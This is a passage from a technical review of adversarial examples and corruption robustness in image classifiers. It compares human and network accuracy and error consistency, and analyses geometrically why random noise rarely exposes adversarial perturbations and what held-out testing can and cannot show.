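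When the layer was not narrowed, the correlation was 0.14 at the weakest setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It rose to 0.79 at the strongest setting, which compresses the layer's outputs into fewer dimensions. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network with spare dimensions, although features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

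### Which explanations fit together?

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different steps. Near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up. A network becomes sensitive to some of those changes because they alter fragile patterns that help it predict the label, and superposition adds sensitivities that don't help. All three may contribute to a large confident set. Nakkiran's examples show that useful patterns and meaningless quirks can both produce errors in the same kind of network.

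Researchers disagree over whether some patterns are fragile in themselves or only because of how a network stores them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that some patterns in the data are inherently fragile, and that any network relying on them is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. The relabelling experiment can't settle the disagreement, because overlap could also explain its result. Gorton and Lewis say the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

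An experiment could test whether superposition or the data causes this vulnerability by removing superposition from a real classifier while keeping its training images and its accuracy on unaltered images the same. If the classifier became robust, superposition would be the cause. If it stayed vulnerable, and a new network could still learn to classify ordinary images from its mislabelled adversarial examples, the cause would be fragile patterns in the data.

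## How do people compare with classifiers on the same images?

If networks fail because they use patterns that people can't see, people and networks should also respond differently to other altered images. Researchers have tested this by showing the same pictures to both. Human accuracy on these pictures can also serve as a standard in testing for how much noise or blur a classifier should tolerate.

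### Noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The participants first studied 25 examples of each breed, which they could look at again during the test. Each test picture appeared first at the strongest of five levels of Gaussian noise or blur. After a wrong answer, it appeared again later at the next weaker level. A correct answer also counted as correct at all the weaker levels. Dodge and Karam tested VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 in the same way.

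People scored 92.9% on clean pictures, about the same as the networks. They were more accurate than the networks on distorted pictures, even when the networks had trained on that distortion. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, because people in a preliminary test still did well at 100. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise. At high distortion, networks without the extra training put most pictures into one or two breeds. The repeated attempts may have favoured people slightly, since a person who sees a picture again can try another breed, while such a network tends to repeat its answer.

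Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight people in a laboratory. They used eight easy classes, such as elephant and flamingo, and showed each picture for only 100 milliseconds, too short for eye movements. People still scored 99.3% on clean pictures. Networks trained on distorted pictures came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, but people remained ahead at the strongest levels.

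By 2021, the best networks outperformed people on average. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 human responses. Some sets degraded the photographs with changes such as noise, blur or low contrast, and others replaced them with sketches or silhouettes. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 everyday classes.

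AlexNet averaged 43.4% over the 17 sets and ResNet-50 averaged 55.9%. Two models beat the human average. A large vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others, scored 73.3%, and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, scored 82.9%. The size of the training set mattered most. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images scored 67.7%, about 12 points more than the standard version.

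The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including the one with uniform noise. People were more accurate on the other five, including blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image only briefly, to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these human responses and also found that people often outperform models under heavy blur. None of these experiments included JPEG compression, so they don't show how well people classify JPEG-compressed images.

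### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that newer networks train on web pictures that already contain the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, for the names of these corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. They also used a CLIP network to measure each test set's distance from LAION's images, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new test, LAION-C.

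Their third piece of evidence is weaker. Models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but a distortion can lower scores simply by destroying more of the picture.

LAION-C has six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
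- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of alternate squares.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures belong to 16 classes, so random guessing would score 6.25%. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models that are now old. Nineteen people each classified 600 pictures in a darkened laboratory, seeing each one for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the 2021 experiments.

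The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
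| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The models' lead comes mostly from three of the six distortions: checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three, the best person and the best model had similar scores, and people beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions. If so, the 55.2% average for the best person combines scores from different people, each the best of only about six.

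The models may also have outscored people partly by using the background. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest, yet some models still chose the right class, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models used the parts of the background that remained visible. When Li and colleagues trained one vision transformer on the six distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, which shows that the distorted pictures contain enough information for much higher scores.

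LAION-C contains no noise, blur or compression, so it tests how models handle unfamiliar distortions and provides little evidence about those that cameras usually produce.

Recognising an object in a damaged picture is a different task from recognising the damage. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Kumar, 2026) tested whether 18 multimodal models could identify the type and strength of a distortion from four options. The best model was right 61.9% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 pictures, and their majority vote scored 65.7%.

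### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to measure how far their mistakes coincide. Let c_obs be the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

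c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. The expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The actual share depends on how many of their 20 errors fall on the same images:

| Images that both get wrong | Images that both get right or both get wrong | κ |
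|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 8 | 76 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree in this sense on at least 90% of images, even if they never get the same image wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures in which shape and texture conflict. In all three tests, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. On the line drawings and the conflicting pictures, the networks' errors matched people's about as often as expected by chance (κ close to zero).

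The 2021 experiments showed that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's mistakes more human. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of the 52 models, but its κ with people was 0.17, lower than the 0.21 of an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP had the highest κ, at 0.28, which was still well below the consistency between people. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people did better than models, but not on the 12 where models beat people.

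Training data seems to affect which mistakes a network makes more than its design does. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ImageNet, but only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s when one had trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of various artworks.

On LAION-C, κ between models and people was at most about 0.45. This figure is hard to interpret because only one person classified each picture, which leaves no way to calculate how consistent people were with one another. Xu and colleagues used the 2021 data, which include several people's responses to each picture. They grouped 65 distortion conditions by how much each lowered human accuracy, then compared models with people at similar levels of difficulty. Models that learn from both images and text matched human errors most consistently, but no model was nearly as consistent with people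 as people were with one another.

### Texture and shape

Networks and people make different mistakes, perhaps partly because they use different parts of the picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They asked participants to choose the class they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

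People chose the shape in 95.9% of responses that matched either the shape or the texture. This share, known as *shape bias*, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Networks can do well on ImageNet by using texture because small details are often enough to identify the class. One network was restricted to patches of 9×9 pixels and could not learn how they fit together, but its five highest-scoring answers still included the correct class for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

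To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The restricted network scored only 10% when trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It was also more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every distortion they tried, except blur.

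Newer networks rely more on shape than older ones, though most still rely on it less than people do. In the 2021 experiments, vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. Among ResNet-50s, shape bias rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training. None of the models tested had as strong a shape bias as people.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues measured a shape bias of 46.9% for a transformer-style model and 41.7% for a convolutional one with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Classifiers built from text-to-image generators may have closed the gap with people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found in 2024 that these classifiers have a human-like shape bias, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and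 colleagues, 2026).

Greater shape bias does not by itself protect a network from corruptions. Adversarial training raised the shape bias of the ResNet-50s in the 2021 experiments, but its strongest setting lowered their average accuracy on the 17 sets from 54.5% to 50.1%. Training on repainted pictures may therefore help partly because the images are more varied, not just because the network relies more on shape.

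### Do adversarial changes affect people?

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so they might fool people too, even though nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and first passed the images through a layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of vision.

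Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale (a limit in the ℓ∞ norm). Changes of this size are noticeable, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that someone with unlimited time would still give the original label. As a control, they added the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size but breaks its alignment with the picture.

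Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

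The perturbation may simply have hidden useful details of the dog, so this result doesn't show that a dog perturbed towards "cat" looked more like a cat. About 50 other people given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors with the adversarial perturbation, at 13.5% compared with 8.9%.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which participants' choices were harder to explain by the perturbation hiding details. In one, participants saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. They had unlimited time to choose the copy that looked more like a cat. In other trials, they chose the copy that looked more like the other class. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the less damaged copy.

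Each experiment had almost 400 participants and used budgets from 2 to 16. On average, people chose the copy that networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. Even at a budget of 2, the effect was statistically reliable, though small (Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20). In the omelette experiment at this budget, people's choices matched the perturbation in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the attack had not targeted.

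A slight bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a wrong label. Participants made relatively few errors when classifying a single adversarial image, even at a budget of 16, so the images still count as adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That would fit Ilyas and colleagues' argument that some perturbations carry real information about a class.

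People were also more sensitive to perturbations made with some networks than with others. When asked which of two adversarial images looked more like the target class, they chose the one made with a transformer-style model more often than the one made with a convolutional model (Cohen's d = 0.91). The transformer-style model's perturbations contained more edges.

Researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common when they classify stranger images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict a network's answers for images such as television static and collages of features. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found weak agreement that varied greatly between people and images. They attribute this agreement to educated guesses from superficial clues such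 as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and other details of the design. Correctly guessing a network's answer therefore doesn't show that a person saw that object in the image.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to changes that people ignore, so it might also make the classifier's categories more like people's. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Under a strong attack at 4/255, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

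The test used images on which two of these classifiers gave different answers. Reznik and colleagues made them with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from lists of numbers:

1. Choose two classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" for one classifier and "race car" for the other.
2. Generate a batch of pictures from slightly different lists of numbers.
3. Score each picture by multiplying the probability that one classifier gives to "lion" by the probability that the other gives to "race car".
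4. Generate a new batch from lists close to the best ones, and repeat.

This search needs no gradients, and its results look more like natural pictures than those of a direct search over pixel values would. It produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Sixty people took part online without a time limit, and ten of them judged each image. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

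Each model predicted individual people's choices about as well as a coin toss (48.6% to 51.3% correct) on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The models stayed near chance on images where all ten people agreed (45.3% to 54.5%) and on choices people said they were certain about (48.0% to 52.6%). On a measure that included confidence, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, agreed weakly with people, but the other two models showed no statistically reliable agreement.

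The 50% figure follows partly from how the researchers chose the images. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, and participants must pick one of those answers, so every choice matches exactly one classifier. Average agreement across the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, and the four reported figures do average 50.0%.

The design did not force each classifier to score 50%, though. If one had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The result with real people shows that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others, and that a search can find many images on which each one differs from a clear human consensus. It does not show that these classifiers agree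 with people only half the time on ordinary photographs.

Classifiers that the search did not target give a fairer estimate of the general gap. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images made to split the other three, and the four matched between 64.6% and 72.0% of human choices. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average, these agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is still specific to unusual images that divide robust classifiers. Nobody can run the same search against an individual person, so we don't know whether people have similar blind spots.

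These results are consistent with the classifiers' robust accuracy. Adversarial training at 4/255 encourages stable answers only within that distance of the training photographs. It does not directly constrain the decision boundaries farther away, and the search was not limited to that distance.

Adversarial training can still make a network's classifications somewhat more like people's. In the 2021 experiments, it raised a ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 0.18 to 0.24, even as accuracy on the altered images fell. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which people tended to agree with an adversarially trained model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But among the 17 additional classifiers, all already robust, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

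## Why does random noise so rarely reveal an adversarial example?

A small, deliberately chosen change can make a network misclassify almost any photograph, yet the network usually still classifies the same photograph correctly after much stronger random noise is added. Szegedy and colleagues observed this difference on MNIST in 2013. Most of the explanation is geometric, and it also shows how many noisy copies of an image a tester would need to find an error.

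### Random directions and the nearest boundary

Let ε be the ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation crosses it only by moving the image at least ε straight towards it. The best attack puts its whole length into that direction, while random noise spreads its length over all n dimensions of the input, so typically only about 1/√n of it points in any one direction. Noise therefore has to be roughly √n times as long as the best attack to cross the boundary, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for an ImageNet one.

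Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved this relation for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They measured robustness to noise as the length at which 1% of random perturbations change the answer. One random perturbation in 100 moves the image towards the boundary by at least 2.33 times the typical amount, so the required length falls from √n·ε to about 0.43√n·ε. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 4s from 5s. The average noise length was 0.97 and the average distance to the boundary was 0.08, a ratio of about 12, which matches 0.43√n for MNIST's 784 pixels. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

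Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to neural networks whose boundaries curve only gently. They also studied a mixture of noise and attack, in which the attacker searches for the worst perturbation but can use only m randomly chosen directions. The shortest perturbation that works then has a length of about

√(n/m) · ε.

With m = n this is an ordinary attack, and with m = 1 it is random noise. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest possible one. The researchers checked the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of n. The average measured length was within 10% of the prediction every time. Searching even a small fraction of the directions is therefore far more efficient than sampling at random.

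The proof applies only if the boundary is very flat. When m is a hundredth of n, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 500 times its distance from the image, and for pure noise the boundary has to be even flatter. Curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these slices were nearly flat except where the borders of different classes met.

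The factor of √n also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that for Gaussian noise in general, the factor is roughly the noise's typical length divided by its standard deviation in the direction of the nearest boundary. Noise that varies mostly in that direction therefore exposes errors at much shorter lengths. The gap between noise and attack can also disappear if size is measured in the ℓ∞ norm and the classifier uses only one pixel, because a random change to that pixel works about as well as a chosen one.

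### The chance that one random perturbation crosses

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a limit on the probability itself. Suppose a tester picks a random point from a ball of radius δ around the image, and a flat boundary passes at distance ε from the centre. The probability that the point lies beyond the boundary is at most

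½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The formula follows from comparing two volumes. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(δ² − ε²), centred on the boundary point nearest the image. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so when n is large, a slightly smaller radius gives a much smaller volume.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. If δ = 5ε, the limit is ½ × 0.96^1,536, or about 3 in 10²⁸. In three dimensions, with the same δ and ε, 35% of the points in the ball would lie beyond the boundary.

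The limit rises to one half as ε approaches zero, so noise easily exposes images right beside the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also found that, in an artificial case where two classes touch, the chance that noise causes an error stays above a fixed level however large n becomes. A weakness stays hidden when the boundary is within reach of an attack but far enough away for noise to miss.

Random noise can miss adversarial examples even when the region of errors is large. When the decision boundary is flat, that region is an entire half of image space, but it takes up only a tiny share of the ball around the image. This is a counterexample to the argument in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) that the volume of adversarial examples must be very small because otherwise a few samples of noise would find one.

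Measurements also suggest that adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. In an ordinary network, the perturbations that reached the boundary in these directions were generally too small to notice. The boundary was usually close in the directions between them too. Random noise can still miss such a large region, because only about 13% of the noise's length lies along 50 directions out of 3,072.

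### What happens in real networks

Sutton and colleagues compared attacks with noise on several sets of images. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network for each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. To attack each correctly classified image, they moved it along the gradient of the loss and recorded the shortest tested distance that caused an error. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the image, each drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that distance. They counted an image as exposed if any of these perturbations changed the network's answer.

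The attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. The table compares the share of these images for which noise revealed an adversarial example with the maximum share possible if the decision boundary were flat. The measured figures are medians over nine of the networks.

| Radius of the ball, compared with the attack | Limit for one perturbation | Limit for 2,000 perturbations | Measured with 2,000 perturbations |
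|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 in 10¹⁹³ | 1 in 10¹⁸⁹ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 in 10²⁸ | 6 in 10²⁵ | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 41% |

Even random noise ten times the length of the attack missed most of the vulnerable images. On the images it did expose, few of the 2,000 noise perturbations changed the classifier's answer. For example, 83 did so for a picture of a cat and four for an aeroplane. The tests also allowed pixel values below 0 and above 1, so the noise was stronger than any image file could hold.

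On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images with a ResNet-50 and 97.1% with a VGG-19. Random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation exposed the vulnerability in 2.5% of these images with the ResNet-50 and 1.4% with the VGG-19. Noise up to five times as long exposed it in almost none.

Noise still produced far more errors than a flat boundary would allow. One likely reason is that the attack overestimated ε. It computed the gradient only once and moved in a straight line, so the length it found is only an upper limit on the true distance, as Sutton and colleagues point out. It also tested lengths in steps of about 0.02, which is coarse for images very close to the boundary.

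By a rough calculation that assumes a flat boundary, 2,000 perturbations at ten times the attack's length have an even chance of exposing a CIFAR-10 image if the attack was 1.6 times as long as necessary. For perturbations at five times the attack's length, the attack would have to be 3.3 times as long as necessary, and for perturbations at twice its length, about 8 times. A one-step attack could plausibly be 1.6 times as long as necessary for many images and 8 times for a few, which roughly matches the pattern in the table. This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where the attack would have to be about 11 times as long as necessary for the images that noise exposed.

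The other likely reason is that real boundaries curve, and even a slight curve matters at these distances. Suppose the boundary curves towards the image in every direction, with a radius of curvature 50 times its distance from the image. About half of random perturbations ten times as long as that distance would then cross it. If the boundary curved away from the image instead, noise would cause even fewer errors than the flat model predicts.

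Paiton and colleagues found both kinds of bend at every boundary point they measured. In ordinary networks, however, the boundary near an image tended to bend away from it on average, which would make noise less effective. They tested different networks from those of Sutton and colleagues, and the boundary could still bend inwards near individual images. Bending could therefore explain some of the exposed images, but an overlong attack seems the better explanation for most of the CIFAR-10 results. Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack would test this.

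### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby errors

Ford and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a network's errors in random noise predict adversarial examples, and that these examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect given those errors.

Their argument starts with the same flat boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value also has standard deviation σ in the direction of the boundary. The noisy image is misclassified when the noise moves it more than ε that way. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, the error rate μ is

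μ = Φ(−ε/σ).

Solving for the distance gives

ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the image. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are typically 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. The number of dimensions affects how far away the noisy copies are, but it doesn't appear in the formula for ε.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. The largest difference was for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

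For an individual image, an estimate based on noise can be much further off. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found that error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different one, "indri", at only 0.024. The estimate from noise was therefore about ten times the distance to the nearest error found.

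Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that if a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, a distance of 0.23 in the example above. This guarantee doesn't cover the original image, to which the same distance applies only if the boundary is roughly flat.

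Without that assumption, a network can resist small perturbations better than an ordinary one but do no better in noise, as Ford and colleagues found with an adversarially trained MNIST network. Noise tests can still be a useful warning about a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had only made gradients hard to use, including JPEG compression, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

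If the two kinds of robustness are linked, training on noise should also help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit, but Sutton and colleagues found little or none. When Sutton and colleagues trained with their strongest noise, which shifted each pixel value by up to 1 in either direction, median test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.0%, and the share of correctly classified images that they could attack successfully rose from 90% to 97%. The two groups measured different things, though. Sutton and colleagues counted any successful attack with an ℓ2 length of up to 5, so an image counted as vulnerable even if training had increased its distance from the boundary from 0.3 to 0.6.

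### Why both results are right

The two results describe the same geometry at different noise strengths. Setting δ to the typical length of Gaussian noise, σ√n, turns the limit of Sutton and colleagues into

½(1 − ε²/(σ²n))^(n/2) ≈ ½ · exp(−ε²/(2σ²)).

The number of dimensions cancels, so only the ratio ε/σ matters. With ε = 0.23 and σ = 0.1, the limit is about 3%, which is consistent with the 1% error rate in Ford and colleagues' example.

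The probabilities are tiny because the noise's length was set to a fixed multiple of ε. Noise five times as long as the attack has a standard deviation of only 0.09ε in each of the 3,072 values, so the boundary is 11 standard deviations away. In the example from Ford and colleagues, the noise is 24 times as long as the attack, and the boundary is only 2.33 standard deviations away.

Random noise almost never produces an adversarial example, but stronger noise often produces errors much farther from the original image. The frequency of those errors suggests how close the nearest error is.

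### How many noisy copies would a tester need?

With a flat boundary, each noisy copy has a probability p = Φ(−ε/σ) of causing an error. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) copies,

which is about 3/p when p is small. The table shows the result for an image with its nearest error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. The second column gives the noise on the 0-to-255 scale.

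| σ | Levels out of 255 | ε/σ | Chance of an error per copy | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 2 | 2.3% | 130 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 4 | 3 in 100,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 5 | 3 in 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |

Halving the noise from 0.25 to 0.125 multiplies the number of copies needed by about 700. Halving it again to about 0.06 would require thousands of trillions of copies. PGD may need only tens or hundreds of gradient computations to find the error.

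A tester could use only strong noise, but the results would be harder to interpret. At σ = 0.25, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is typically at a Euclidean distance of about 14 from the original, which is too far for an error to count as an adversarial example. The classifier may also have failed because the noise hid the object. To learn about small perturbations, the tester must estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the error rate, which again assumes that the boundary is flat. Randomised smoothing, a method for proving robustness, avoids this assumption by replacing the classifier with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image.

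Corruption benchmarks also usually include only one noisy copy of each image at each severity. That is enough to measure average accuracy over thousands of images, but it reveals almost nothing about how close any one image is to an error.

Even a perfect score on many noisy copies is weak evidence that no error lies nearby. If a classifier gets all N copies right, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such copies is below about 3/N. With 1,000 copies at σ = 0.1, that limit is 0.3%, which means the nearest error is at least 0.27 away if the boundary is flat. A million copies would raise that distance only to 0.45. The tester would need more than 10⁶⁷ copies for a 95% chance of exposing an error at a distance of 1.74, the largest distance within the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

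## Does testing across the conditions of use catch these failures?

Testing across the conditions of use can catch sensitivity to noise, blur and compression if the tester includes these corruptions at realistic strengths. It rarely catches adversarial examples, because the tester picks images that represent ordinary use, and these almost never include adversarial examples.

### Random samples of photographs

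The most common test uses a *held-out test set*, a collection of labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on. If the photographs are an independent random sample from the conditions of use and the classifier gets all N of them right, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 3/N, the same limit as for noisy copies. For 10,000 photographs, that is 0.03%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million photographs without a failure.

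The limit is weaker for rare conditions. If 1% of pictures show snow, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 snowy ones, and classifying all of them correctly limits the failure rate in snow to about 3%. Near-duplicates also weaken the limit, because a thousand frames from one video provide much less evidence than a thousand separate pictures.

The limit applies only to the kind of pictures in the sample. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a network can do well on such a sample and still have an adversarial example close to almost every picture in it.

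A good score can also hide sensitivity to ordinary corruptions if the test photographs are all clean. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants from phone pictures. It got 99.57% of 1,870 held-out pictures right. They then applied five corruptions to the same pictures, each at five strengths:

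| Corruption | Accuracy at the strongest level | Average over the five levels |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 67.81% | 91.85% |
| Gaussian blur | 64.06% | 90.40% |
| Darkening | 23.21% | 65.88% |
| Added noise | 20.16% | 63.37% |
| Brightening | 23.85% | 56.40% |

The strongest JPEG compression raised the number of errors from 8 to about 600. Accuracy stayed above 95% at the first four levels, so a test that stopped at the fourth would have missed the drop. Noise did more harm and at an earlier level, with accuracy falling from 97.11% at the second level to 67.33% at the third.

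Mandal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how they collected the pictures. They photographed the plants under controlled lighting against a uniform background and stored the files as JPEGs, so the training pictures contained no strong noise or large changes in exposure. The held-out pictures were collected the same way and also lacked these conditions.

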